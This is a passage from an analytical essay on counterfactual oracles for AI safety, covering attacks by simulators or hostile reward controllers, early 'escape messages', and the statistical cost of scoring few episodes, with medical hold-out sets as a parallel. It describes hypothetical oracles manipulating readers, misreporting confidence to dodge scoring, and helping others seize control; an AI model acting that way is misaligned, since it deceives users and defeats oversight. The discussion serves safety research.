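If the oracle initially assigns B a higher probability than A, it will still do so after millions of accurate forecasts, because the evidence does not change the odds. On Tuesday it gives the answer it predicts the simulators will reward. An oracle on the real Earth has seen the same data, so it gives the same answer even though nobody intervenes there, and that answer might help the simulators take over the real world. Dai adds that the oracle's belief might even be correct in some sense, since there could be many simulated copies of its situation and only one real one.

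Ordinary supervised learning has the same problem. A model trained on a fixed dataset can fit the past perfectly and still predict a change on a certain date. Online learning helps a little, because the first scored episode after Tuesday contradicts B. But people may read many bad answers before that episode, and another hypothesis could predict that the change comes a month later.

Ofer raised a related possibility in the comments. An oracle that cares only about its current loss might arrange for many "luckier" copies of itself to run, each almost certain to output the right value, so that it would probably be one of them. Christiano replied that training penalises this behaviour if it appears in the training episodes, so it is reasonable to call it an inner alignment problem, and Ofer agreed.

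#### A hostile controller of the reward

In the second problem, the hostile party is on the real Earth. The oracle predicts that an unaligned AI or an unfriendly government will gain control of its labels or rewards, and it gives answers that benefit that party at the user's expense.

A small calculation shows what the size of the effect depends on. Suppose an oracle forecasts the price that will be on record when the program scores it. It thinks there is a 1% chance that a hostile agent will control the record by then and enter a price of 0. Under the quadratic score, its best forecast is

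0.99 × 94 + 0.01 × 0 = 93.06

This is less than one unit below the honest forecast. But if the agent could enter any number, a promised label of −9,306 would bring the best forecast down to 0. A scorer that rejects impossible prices prevents this, as long as the hostile agent doesn't also control the scorer. Answers in prose are easier to manipulate, since the agent could reward one message and penalise all others.

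The hostile agent would also need a reason to give a manipulative answer. Such an answer gains it nothing in a scored episode, because nobody reads it. The agent gains only when people read the answer and act on it. An oracle that can't predict the draw gives the same answer in both cases, so the agent would be accepting a lower score in one possible world to help its counterpart in another, where the draw came out differently. Decision theorists call this kind of choice *counterfactual mugging*, and they disagree about whether a rational agent should make the sacrifice.

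Supervised learning on a finished dataset mostly avoids this problem because the labels exist before the hostile agent gains control. Any system whose labels arrive after its answers is exposed to the problem, even if nobody reads those answers.

#### Unsafe approximations of people

The third problem arises when the oracle has to approximate its prediction. Dai suggests that an oracle asked about human behaviour might then predict what a human-like agent with non-human values would do.

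Suppose an oracle predicts whether a manager would approve business plans. It learns the rule that the manager approves any plan with a high enough expected profit, which matches 98% of the manager's real decisions. In the other 2%, the manager rejects a profitable plan because it relies on fraud. The oracle's average accuracy is high, but a company that used it to approve plans would approve the fraudulent ones too.

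More scored episodes would correct this if the network could represent a better rule. If the network is too limited, or the manager's reasoning too complicated, some error will remain no matter how much data the network gets. That error may also be hardest to remove in decisions where values matter, because most decisions test the oracle's understanding of the business and few test whether it shares the manager's scruples.

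Every system that learns to predict people has this problem, including ordinary supervised models trained on human writing. It is especially serious for Christiano's counterfactual oversight, in which the system acts on a predicted human verdict. Dai's own suggestions for using an oracle also have it. In the contest thread, he proposed asking what some people would write if they thought for a while. This would save the user the wait but replace the thinkers with an approximation.

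### Harmful answers before the oracle has learned

All of this concerns an oracle that has already learned to forecast well, but Trazzi worried about the period before that. An untrained oracle tries out answers more or less at random, and people read most of them. He feared that it might stumble on an "escape message", a text so convincing that people would release the AI or run a program included in the text. Shutting the oracle down after it answers would not help, because people would still have the message.

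One participant replied that an escape message would not be a problem if people read it only in rewarded episodes. In this design, people read the answer only in unrewarded episodes, which occur with probability 1 − ε. Another participant agreed that nothing in the design blocks such a message, but thought the probability of producing one at random was infinitesimal. This participant saw a real danger only if training pushed the oracle towards such messages, or if they were unusually common among the answers it was moving towards. Trazzi said he saw no reason to expect either. His remaining worry was about extremely small values of ε.

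Rough arithmetic supports the reply if the oracle starts at random. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them were dangerous, the chance of producing one in a single attempt would be about 1 in 10⁴³.

A modern language model, however, has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, some of it manipulative, so it writes fluently, not randomly, before its first scored episode. Training the oracle in advance, as Dai suggests, therefore reduces the number of bad early forecasts but makes a persuasive message much more likely than the arithmetic implies. How likely depends on what the model learned beforehand, which the counterfactual design does not control.

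An oracle that may answer only with a number has no room for a message, but its early answers can still do harm, without any manipulation, if people trust it before it has learned enough. Suppose an untrained oracle forecasts share prices by picking whole numbers from 0 to 200 at random, and that any published forecast below 50 starts a panic, as in the earlier example. With ε = 0.01, people would read 99 forecasts on average before the oracle was first corrected in training. About a quarter of those forecasts would be below 50, so about 25 would start a panic.

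The simplest precaution is to set ε to 1 at the start, so that every answer stays sealed and every episode trains the oracle. The designers can lower ε once the forecasts are good enough to publish. This first stage is the same as training the oracle in isolation, as Dai and Trazzi discussed, except that the questions and outcomes come from the period just before people start to use it.

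## How much data rare scoring costs

Setting ε to 1 gives the oracle a label from every episode but leaves Alice no answers to read. Once she starts using the answers, she wants ε to be small, because she gets no answer in a scored episode. But T episodes produce only about εT labels. At ε = 0.01, a million questions produce about 10,000 labels, and Alice gives up as many answers.

### What a forecaster loses by seeing few outcomes

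*Label-efficient prediction* is the branch of learning theory that studies forecasters who see only some of the outcomes, or labels, they predict. Helmbold and Panizza proposed the problem in 1997. In *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction* (2005), Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz worked out the best possible performance for a fixed number of labels.

The problem has n rounds and N experts. In each round, every expert predicts 0 or 1, for instance whether a share price will fall (0) or rise (1). The forecaster sees these predictions, makes its own, and then decides whether to look at the outcome. If the forecaster's prediction is wrong, it counts as an error even if the forecaster doesn't look. Each expert could be a different setting of a network's parameters, so that finding the best expert amounts to training the network.

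The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the number of errors the forecaster makes beyond those of the best single expert:

R = L − minᵢ Lᵢ

L is the forecaster's total number of errors and Lᵢ is the total for expert i. If the best expert is wrong 200 times in 1,000 rounds and the forecaster is wrong 260 times, the regret is 60, or 0.06 per round. A forecaster with low regret can still be inaccurate if the best expert is inaccurate too.

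Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, restate the main lower bound from the 2005 paper. If a forecaster looks at m outcomes, there are situations in which its expected regret is at least

c · n · √(ln(N − 1) / m)

where c is a constant. The square root comes from the difficulty of telling experts apart. With 100 labels, the measured error rate of an expert who is right half the time is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 labels by about half a point. The forecaster can't reliably distinguish two experts whose true error rates are closer than that. The logarithm is there because a larger group of experts is more likely to include a bad one who has been lucky so far.

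The theory fits the counterfactual oracle if the outcome in each round is the one that would follow if nobody read the answer. That outcome does not depend on the answer, and Alice observes it only in scored episodes. Substituting m = εn and dividing by n gives the excess error per round:

c · √(ln(N − 1) / (εn))

This bound is larger than the one for scoring every episode by a factor of 1/√ε, which is ten at ε = 0.01. To make up the difference, the oracle needs 100 times as many rounds, because the bound depends on the number of labels, εn, rather than the number of rounds.

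| Scoring probability ε | Labels from a million episodes | Bound on excess error, compared with ε = 1 | Episodes needed to match ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 3.2 times larger | 10 times as many |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10 times larger | 100 times as many |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 32 times larger | 1,000 times as many |
| 0.00001 | 10 | 316 times larger | 100,000 times as many |

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also have a result that sounds much more encouraging. Regret per round can shrink to zero even if the number of labels grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. The 2004 conference version, by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, gives a sufficient labelling rate of order (ln n)(ln ln n)²/n, which is about 95 labels in a million rounds, ignoring constants. So Alice could keep lowering ε forever, and the oracle would still eventually do about as well per round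 as the best expert.

"Eventually" may mean a very long time, though. Halving the excess error takes four times as many labels, and at this rate the number of labels grows from 95 to 380 only after roughly 65 trillion rounds.

### Why chance should pick the scored episodes

Castro and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the best way to choose which outcomes to look at is to flip a coin, regardless of what has happened so far. The coin-flipping forecaster's guarantee matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, so a more complex rule can't improve much on it.

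If Alice scored every hundredth answer instead of flipping a coin to decide which to score, one expert might happen to be right on exactly those questions and wrong on all the others. The oracle would then learn to follow that expert. Independent coin flips make such a coincidence very unlikely.

Even a partly random timetable can fail. Devulapalli, Wu and colleagues, in *Agnostic Continuous-Time Online Learning* (2025), study a learner that makes predictions continuously over a period of length T but may check the truth only S times. Between checks its predictor stays fixed, as the oracle does during read episodes. Their simplest method cuts the period into S equal blocks and checks once in each block, at a random moment. The loss at that moment is, on average, the loss over the whole block. If an ordinary online learner has regret R(S) after S rounds, the regret over the whole period is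 therefore at most

T · R(S) / S

R(S) usually grows like √S, so the bound is proportional to T/√S. With S = εT and ε = 0.01, this gives the same tenfold loss. Devulapalli and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for a broad class of problems.

The method assumes that the world doesn't react to the checks. Suppose that in every block the questions are easy until the check happens and then become hard. The learner is checked only on easy questions, so it can do no better than guess on the hard ones. On average the hard questions fill half of each block, and the learner gets half of them wrong, so its regret is T/4 however many checks it makes. The paper's remedy is to draw each new checking time from an interval that starts at the last check, and weight the losses to correct for the uneven intervals. This brings the regret back to the same order as before.

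Alice faces the same danger if she decides to score exactly one answer in every hundred. Once she has scored it, everyone knows that the rest of the hundred will go unscored. Drawing independently for each question avoids this.

### Scoring doubtful answers more often

The worst case is pessimistic because a forecaster could save its labels for the rounds in which the experts disagree. When they all agree, the outcome does little to tell them apart.

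Castro and colleagues start with the case in which one unknown expert is always right. The forecaster follows the majority of the experts who have not yet made a mistake. Whenever the forecaster errs and sees the outcome, it can discard at least half of the remaining experts, so with full labelling it makes at most log₂ N errors, which is nine for 1,000 experts. The same limit on expected errors holds if the forecaster looks at the outcome only with probability

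−1 / log₂(share of the remaining experts in the minority)

The forecaster always looks when the experts are split evenly. It looks half the time when a quarter of them dissent, a tenth of the time when one in 1,024 does, and never when they are unanimous.

When no expert is perfect, the forecaster gives each expert a weight that falls with its observed mistakes. If A is the weighted share of experts predicting 1, the forecaster predicts 1 with probability A and looks at the outcome with probability

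min(4A(1 − A) + η/3, 1)

Here η is the learning rate, which controls how much a mistake lowers an expert's weight. The forecaster has the same standard worst-case guarantee as one that sees every outcome. If the best expert beats each of the others by an expected margin of at least Δ in every round, the forecaster needs only about √n/Δ² labels over n rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million rounds and a margin of 0.2, that is 25,000 labels, or 2.5% of the outcomes.

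The ignored factors can be large. In a simulation with 50,000 rounds and 225 experts, neighbouring experts were so similar that the proven bound exceeds the number of rounds, so it guarantees no saving. The forecaster still used far fewer labels than there were rounds, and its regret was only slightly higher than that of a forecaster that received every label.

For a counterfactual oracle, A is also the forecaster's own prediction, and a confident answer has the smallest chance of being scored. An oracle that maximises its reward could therefore gain by reporting more or less certainty than it has. Alice can remove that incentive, on average, with the same weights that correct for unequal scoring probabilities.

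Two problems remain even with this correction. First, a confidently wrong or manipulative oracle would escape scoring for longest, and people are most likely to act on confident answers. Second, the draw would reveal information about the forecast, which a plain coin flip would not. If investors learn that today's forecast has gone into sealed storage, they can infer that the oracle was probably unsure about the company, and they may sell. The label would then describe a market that has reacted to a hint about the answer.

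As a compromise, Alice could flip the plain coin for every question and run extra draws for the doubtful ones. The episodes the plain coin chose would still be a fair sample for checking the oracle. But she would have to keep the results of the extra draws secret, which is hard if her investors expect a forecast every morning.

### One decision in 100,000

The biased coin in Christiano's example comes up heads 0.001% of the time, far below the rate implied by the label-efficient bounds. He gives two reasons for not lowering the probability to zero.

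The first is to keep the human overseer in practice, since someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. Christiano considers this a very weak requirement because it applies to the person, not to each machine. One person could oversee a warehouse with thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day, or even a few a month. Suppose each machine makes 1,000 decisions a day, and each decision has a 0.001% chance of going to a human. On average, a human would then get one decision every 100 days from a single machine, or ten a day from a thousand machines.

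An oracle that forecasts share prices needs no human judge, but a similar problem affects its labels. If Alice almost never has to invest without a forecast, she may forget how. The oracle would then predict what happens when an investor who depends on forecasts suddenly has none.

Training data is the second reason. Christiano thinks that a sophisticated system would need very few direct observations of its overseer, because it could learn from related information. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the speaker would object to dropping them, without ever having seen a plan to drop boxes rejected. A weak system might have to consult its overseer regularly, and Christiano expects many systems to fall in between. A predictor that could handle more remote counterfactuals might not need a real overseer at all, because it could predict what a person would say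 if trained for the job. Christiano sets this possibility aside and assumes that the system must sometimes consult its overseer.

This does not contradict the lower bound, which assumes that the forecaster learns about outcomes only from its labels and the experts' predictions, and that the outcomes may be the worst possible for it. Christiano is betting that human judgements are nothing like this worst case. The bet looks safer for ordinary objections to dropping boxes than for the unusual cases in which people most want an overseer.

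#### Training in advance

Dai's suggestion of training the oracle first and updating it online afterwards addresses the ln N term in the bounds, which measures how much the forecaster has to learn if it starts with equal weight on every expert. Castro and colleagues' proof also allows unequal starting weights. In guarantees of this type, if the expert that turns out to be best starts with a share w of the total weight, ln(1/w) replaces ln N.

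With a million experts, ln N is 13.8. If earlier training has put half of the weight on the right expert, ln(1/w) is 0.69, and the forecaster needs about a twentieth as many labels for the same guarantee. If earlier training was misleading and left the best expert with a trillionth of the weight, ln(1/w) is 27.6, and the forecaster needs twice as many labels as it would starting from scratch. So the potential gain is proportionally much larger than the potential loss. The gain shrinks as the world becomes less like the old data, and an oracle that everyone consults may speed up that change.

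#### Unlabelled data

A *semi-supervised* learner combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. In his Arbital post on training data, Christiano says that a sophisticated semi-supervised learner under counterfactual oversight would need about as much data as a learner with no labels. On this view, the learner's main task is to understand the world, and it then uses a few labels to learn which part of that understanding to apply. This is his judgement, and he gives no proof or experiment to support it.

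Episodes in which the forecast is read supply plenty of unlabelled data, since they contain real questions. The oracle can safely use their outcomes only as background information for later questions. Published forecasts have influenced those outcomes, so training on them as labels would bring back self-confirming forecasts.

#### Sharing labels between copies

Because the bounds depend on the total number of labels, many copies of a system can pool their labels and keep ε very low. If each copy handles the same number of questions, a thousand copies with ε = 0.00001 collect as many labels as one copy with ε = 0.01. Pooling works well for machines in separate warehouses but badly for copies that all forecast the same share price, because a thousand sealed forecasts of one price still produce only one outcome to learn from.

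#### When a scored case is not lost

In counterfactual oversight, a judged decision can be better than an unjudged one if the human's verdict arrives in time to act on it. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) analyses this situation. One of its examples is a platform that moderates posts automatically and can send only k of them to human reviewers. Each review reveals the best action before the platform has to act.

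If the platform learns only from the k reviewed posts, its regret over T posts is of order T/√k or T²/k², whichever is smaller. If each label arrived too late to use on its own post, as ordinary labels do, the regret would be of order T/√k. For a million posts, the two expressions are equal at 10,000 reviews, so the platform gains nothing from having labels in time when ε is 0.01 or below. At ε = 0.1, having them in time reduces the regret from about 3,200 to about 100, ignoring constants. A share-price oracle cannot benefit in this way, because Alice no longer needs a forecast of Friday's price once it is known.

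### Questions within questions

Labels become far scarcer when one question depends on others. In Hubinger's scheme, for example, a person answers the main question with the oracle's help on subquestions. The oracle could use its subanswers to make the person's main answer easier to predict. To prevent this, Hubinger's strictest proposal was to reward the oracle only if all the subanswers are erased too.

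If the main question and its k subquestions have separate draws, the probability that all of them are erased is

ε^(k+1)

With ε = 0.01 and three subquestions, this probability is one in 100 million. A four-level tree with two subquestions per question contains 15 questions, which lowers the probability to 10⁻³⁰, so in practice the oracle would never receive a label.

Hubinger proposed two ways to relax the rule. One is to raise the probability of erasure with each subquestion. If the main question is erased 1% of the time and each of its three subquestions is then erased with probability 0.9, all four are erased in about 0.7% of cases. The oracle then gets nearly as many labels as it would from the main question alone. However, an oracle that can identify a subquestion can predict that its answer is unusually likely to be scored.

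The other is to make the reward grow exponentially with the depth at which the erasure occurs, so that most of the expected reward comes from complete erasures. This changes the oracle's expected reward but doesn't produce any more labels, so if a reward arrives only once in 100 million episodes, multiplying it by 100 million helps little.

A single draw for the whole tree would raise the probability back to ε. But Dai had a more basic objection to any scheme that aims to erase every subanswer. The person would have to work through the whole tree unaided, and the number of questions grows exponentially with the tree's depth. The person would run out of time, and the oracle would learn to predict an unfinished answer.

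Christiano doubted that complete erasure was necessary, because if each run of the oracle cares only about its own question, people can read the answers to the subquestions without giving it a reason to manipulate them. Hubinger agreed that his original scheme might then work, but thought designers had little control over whether training produces such an oracle. Labels are therefore scarce in nested questions because the design doesn't rely on each run caring only about its own question.

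### Hold-out groups for medical risk scores

Medicine faces a version of the same trade-off. Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and treatment changes the outcomes used to train the next scoring model. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating*, calculate how many patients should go without a score to provide training data for the next model.

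Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main example is the ASPRE score, which estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but has slight risks itself, so doctors give it mainly to women with high scores. In a deliberately exaggerated illustration, a group of patients has a 60% risk under ordinary care. Doctors use the score to identify them and treat nearly all of them, and only 2% develop the condition. When a new score is trained on these results, the group gets a low score. Doctors then take less care with them, and the risk rises to 70%, higher than if there had never been a score.

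Repeated retraining might settle at a stable score, but that can be undesirable too. Suppose a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. A score of 30% could then lead to moderate treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The score would be accurate, but the patient would get less treatment than a 50% risk warrants. Doctors need to know the risk without the score, so the counterfactual forecast is the useful one here, even though it won't match what happens after they act on it.

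The proposed remedy is to randomly choose some patients shortly before each update and not calculate scores for them. These patients receive the best care available without a score, and the new model learns only from their results. Using patients who had a score but received no treatment would not be enough, since doctors left them untreated partly because of their scores.

#### Calculating the best size

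If N patients arrive between updates and n of them go without a score, the total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n other patients. The cost could be the number of cases of pre-eclampsia. A larger hold-out group increases the first term but improves the score for everyone else.

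Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that there is a best size for the held-out set under four conditions. The cost per held-out patient must not depend on the number of patients held out. More training data must always improve the score, but with diminishing returns. A score trained on too little data must be worse than no score, and one trained on enough data must be better.

The answer is simple if costs are measured from the level that a perfect score would achieve, and k₂(n) = a/n for some constant a. Then

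ℓ(n) = k₁n + aN/n − a

Setting the derivative, k₁ − aN/n², to zero gives

n = √(aN / k₁)

Applied to Alice, N is the number of questions she asks between updates, k₁ is the cost of losing an answer, and her best scoring probability is

ε = n/N = √(a / (k₁N))

Suppose that each lost answer reduces the oracle's value to her by 1 unit, and that errors reduce it by 100/n units for each answer she reads from an oracle with n labels. With a million questions, she should score 10,000, so ε is 1%. With 100 million, she should score 100,000, so ε falls to 0.1%. At the best number of scored questions, lost answers and errors reduce the value by almost the same amount, about 10,000 units each in the first case.

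The square root depends on the loss from errors falling in proportion to 1/n. If it fell only as 1/√n, like the worst-case regret per round, the best number of labels would grow roughly as N^(2/3). A hundred times as many questions would then require about 22 times as many labels instead of ten. In both cases the best ε shrinks as the oracle is used more widely, which supports Christiano's view that ε can be tiny for large systems.

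#### The result for pre-eclampsia

In an earlier version of the paper, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply the method to a population of 5 million people with 80,000 pregnancies a year. If doctors update the score every five years, N is 400,000. The number of patients is known, and past records give the cost of care without a score. k₂(n) is harder to estimate because it requires training models on samples of different sizes and measuring how their errors fall.

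One of their two algorithms assumes that the cost follows a power law, an⁻ᵇ + c, and picks each new sample size to reduce the uncertainty about the best one. It gives an optimal holdout size of 10,271 women, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. The other algorithm fits a more flexible curve and gives 13,313. The expected numbers of cases over five years are almost identical, at 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little near the optimum. The original patient data were not public, so the curve comes from synthetic data designed to resemble them.

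The recommended group is about 3% of the pregnancies. When the best size is uncertain, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise making the group too large rather than too small. In Alice's example with a million questions, scoring 9,000 too many raises her total cost from about 20,000 units to about 24,000, while scoring 9,000 too few raises it to about 101,000. A free software package, *OptHoldoutSize*, does the calculation.

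#### Who bears the cost

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding a useful score from some patients can be better than giving it to everyone, because a hold-out group confines the harm to a few patients, while an outdated or misleading score affects everyone. They prove, under assumptions that include gradual but unpredictable change in the true risks, that the excess loss from never updating the score, or from retraining it on patients who had scores, grows at least in proportion to the population size N. With hold-out groups and suitably frequent updates, it grows only as N^(2/3).

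The argument depends on k₁ being finite. If leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable, no hold-out group is small enough, and everyone has to accept a worse score. The method is easier to justify for tooth decay than for a condition that can kill. Alice faces the same limit if some of her questions are too important to go unanswered.

Doctors may also learn how the score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients without one. The held-out patients would benefit, but their outcomes would no longer show what happens without the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to held-out patients, where that is ethical. If the doctors' new habits last, the change does little harm, because care without a score has changed and the next model should reflect that. Similarly, an investor who has read a thousand forecasts may apply what they learned from them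 on a day when the forecast is erased.

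## Noise in learning and in measuring errors

Scoring episodes rarely gives the oracle few labels, but it does not make those labels less accurate. If Friday's price is 40, the scoring program records 40 whether it scores one answer in a hundred or all of them. The noise comes from using a handful of scored episodes to estimate which adjustment would help on average. The amount of noise also depends on how the training procedure handles unscored episodes.

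### Skipping and weighting

Let g be the gradient that an episode would produce if the draw selected it, for one of the network's internal numbers. It varies between episodes, with mean μ and variance σ². The simplest procedure uses g in scored episodes and changes nothing in the others. Because the draw is independent of g, the adjustment per episode then has

mean = εμ

variance = εσ² + ε(1 − ε)μ²

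Designers could instead multiply every scored gradient by 1/ε, so that each scored episode stands in for the unscored ones around it. This is *importance weighting*, and it gives

mean = μ

variance = σ²/ε + (1 − ε)μ²/ε

The table takes μ = 0.1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| Procedure | Mean adjustment | Standard deviation | Noise relative to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every episode | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
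| Score 1 in 100 and skip the rest | 0.001 | 0.1005 | 100.5 |
| Score 1 in 100 and multiply by 100 | 0.1 | 10.05 | 100.5 |

Weighting restores the mean but raises the noise by the same factor, so a constant weight has the same effect as a larger learning rate (a larger step for each adjustment). In both cases, the relative noise is about ten times what it would be with full scoring. This is the same factor of 1/√ε as in the label-efficient bounds.

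The σ² term comes from having few labels, and no calculation can remove it. The μ² term comes from chance variation in the number of episodes selected for scoring, which is typically between 90 and 110 in a run of 10,000. Designers can remove the μ² term by dividing the total adjustment by the actual number of scored episodes, but here it makes up only about 1% of the variance.

### Weights for unequal chances

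Weights are necessary when some questions are more likely to be scored than others. In the earlier example, Alice scores routine questions with probability 0.011 and important ones with probability 0.001, and weighting recovers the true error rate of 2.9%. But each scored mistake on an important question counts as 1,000 mistakes. Over a million episodes, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.17 if she scored every question with probability 0.01. She would need about seven times as many episodes to match that precision.

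For the same total number of scores, she would get the least noise by scoring about 3.3% of the important questions, where the oracle errs often, and 0.74% of the routine ones. This policy, the opposite of the one that tempts her, would reduce the standard error to 0.13 points.

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, study a learner that chooses a labelling probability for each example and weights each label it gets by the reciprocal of that probability. They call variance the method's biggest challenge. They prove that if no probability falls below p_min, the learner needs at most 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning. At p_min = 0.01 this bound is 20,000 times as many labels, but it covers the worst patterns of unequal weights. With a constant ε of 0.01, the variance formula gives only about 100 times as many episodes.

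Their remedy is to set each labelling probability to the largest difference in loss between any two predictors still in contention. Losses then get a large weight only where the remaining predictors nearly agree, so the weight multiplies a small difference. Without such a rule, a single label can have a drastic effect. Castro and colleagues divide each observed loss by its labelling probability before updating the experts' weights. With a learning rate of 0.01, a mistake that was certain to be observed reduces an expert's weight by 1%, but one with a 1 in 100 chance of being observed reduces it by 63%.

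Correcting weights can also be small. In the continuous-time method of Devulapalli and colleagues, a check after a wait of w gets the weight 1 − w/Δ, where Δ is the longest possible wait. The weight is the chance that the current predictor would still have been in use at that moment, so it never exceeds 1 and no single check can dominate.

### Whether a missing score counts as zero

Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula gives the oracle a reward of zero in every episode where its answer is read. In his discussion with Dai, Trazzi objected that these zeros would accumulate in the oracle's history and might mislead it so badly that it never learned anything. Dai asked why training could not skip those episodes. Trazzi agreed that this would work, but his impression from talking to Armstrong was that Armstrong considered a zero reward equivalent to skipping, or at worst a cause of slower learning.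 The original experiment can't show whether the zeros affect learning, because its network received no feedback outside erasures.

In *monitored* decision problems, a learner sees its rewards only some of the time. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes rewards that are mostly zero but always visible from rewards that the learner cannot observe. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves, so that the rewards stop arriving although the task has not changed. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula the zero is the real reward, while in the supervised procedure an unscored answer has a real loss that nobody computes. Whether this difference matters depends on the learning algorithm.

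#### Supervised learning

Under plain gradient descent, a zero gradient leaves the network unchanged, just as skipping the update would. Some common variants change the network even when the gradient is zero, because they carry over momentum from earlier steps or shrink all the weights slightly at every step. Skipping the update is therefore the safe choice.

An episode with zero loss also must not be given a label of zero. If a program filled in every missing share price with 0, the average label for the company in the earlier example would be 0.01 × 94 = 0.94, and the oracle would learn to forecast that price.

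#### Reinforcement learning with a baseline

Many reinforcement learners compare each reward with a typical one, called the *baseline*. Suppose ε = 0.01 and an oracle gives two answers equally often. When the draw selects them, one always scores 0.8 and the other 0.6, where a perfect answer scores 1. The table shows how many episodes pass before the expected push towards the better answer equals one standard error.

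| Unscored episodes | Baseline | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | 0.7, the average score | 99 |
| Zero reward | None | 4,999 |
| Zero reward | 0.007, the average over all episodes | 4,950 |
| Zero reward | 0.7 | About 485,000 |

The average update is the same in every row, because a baseline that does not depend on the oracle's answer cancels out on average. The zeros therefore add no bias. With no baseline they add no noise either, since a reward of zero produces no update. However, the zeros distort a baseline that includes them. A learner that skips unscored episodes can compare a reward of 0.8 with a baseline of 0.7, while one that averages in the zeros compares it with 0.007. Keeping the baseline at 0.7 and feeding in the zeros is far worse, because 99 episodes in 100 then count as failures.

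#### Fitting rewards to answers

Trazzi's worry fits best a learner that estimates the average reward for each answer and cannot tell which episodes the program scored. For the same two answers, the averages are 0.008 and 0.006, a gap of 0.002. After n episodes of each answer, the variance of the estimated gap is

(0.8² + 0.6²) × 0.01 × 0.99 / n = 0.0099 / n

The gap equals one standard error when √(0.0099/n) = 0.002, which gives n = 2,475 episodes per answer. It equals two standard errors at 9,900 episodes per answer. A learner that ignores unscored episodes needs about 100 episodes, on average, to get one scored example of an answer, and in this noiseless case that example gives the exact score.

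The handicap of about 25 to 1 is nearly the same for any small ε, but it grows as the answers get closer in quality. For scores of 0.80 and 0.79, the confused learner needs about 1.25 million episodes per answer. It still ranks the answers correctly eventually if it uses all its past episodes. Many learners gradually discount old episodes to adapt to change. If this one effectively averages its last 1,000 tries of each answer, the standard error for the original pair stays at about 0.003, which is larger than the gap, however long it runs. Trazzi was right about a learner that discounts in this way, while the view he attributed to Armstrong is right for plain gradient descent and, if slower learning is acceptable, for reinforcement learning.

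#### When the learner controls the scoring

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, compared treating unseen rewards as zero with skipping them, using a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a grid. The robot gains a point for watering a dry plant, loses a point for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It sees these rewards only if it asks to be monitored, and it loses 0.2 each time it asks. The best policy is to learn the task and then stop asking.

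Neither simple method found that policy. The robot trained with zeros in place of unobserved rewards asked for monitoring at every step, because watering appeared worthless without it. The robot that skipped unobserved rewards asked only when it watered, since it had learned about watering only from monitored steps. A third robot used a separate network, trained on the observed rewards, to predict the missing ones, and soon stopped asking for monitoring. Skipping unobserved rewards is enough for a counterfactual oracle only because the oracle cannot influence which episodes are held out.

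The predicted rewards could also be wrong about objects that never appeared under monitoring. When monitoring covered only the left half of the room, the robot correctly kept watering plants in the right half, but it also watered the cacti, which grew only there, and lost a point each time. An oracle that learned from predicted scores could make the same mistake about any kind of question that was never included in the random draw.

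### Error bars on monitoring

Alice also uses the scored episodes to judge whether the oracle is good enough to trust. From 10,000 episodes at ε = 0.01 she gets about 100 scores. If the oracle gets 5% of its answers wrong, the standard error of her estimate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. Five mistakes in 100 scores are compatible with true error rates from about 1.6% to 11.3%. To bring the standard error down to half a point, she needs 1,900 scores and therefore 190,000 episodes.

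The same scarcity of scores delays the discovery of a sudden change in the error rate. Suppose the rate jumps from 5% to 15% overnight. Each wrong answer among the scores triples the odds in favour of the higher rate, and each right answer multiplies them by about 0.89. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 70 scores on average, which means 70 episodes if the program scores every one, but 7,000 at ε = 0.01. Over those 7,000 episodes, people read about 1,000 wrong answers, some 700 more than at the old rate. A jump to 50% can be detected within about ten scores, so the delay is worst for changes that are large enough to do harm but too small to detect quickly.

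Numerical forecasts can be even harder to monitor, because outcomes are noisy even with the best possible forecast. In the share-price example, the best forecast of 94 has an average squared error of 324, but individual squared errors are either 36 or 2,916, with a standard deviation of 864. If the oracle drifted to forecasting 100, its average squared error would rise by only 36. Alice would need 576 scores, which would take 57,600 episodes, to reduce the standard error of the average to 36.

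She needs far fewer scores if she keeps an old copy of the oracle and scores both versions against the same outcomes, with both answers sealed. Most of the luck then affects both scores equally and cancels when she subtracts one from the other. The difference has a standard deviation of 216 instead of 864, so 36 scores are enough.

### Decision markets

Economists face a similar problem in *decision markets*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts forecast what would happen under each action, and a decision maker reads the forecasts and picks an action. As with Hudson's hospital, an expert can gain by steering the choice, because nobody can score the forecasts about the actions not taken.

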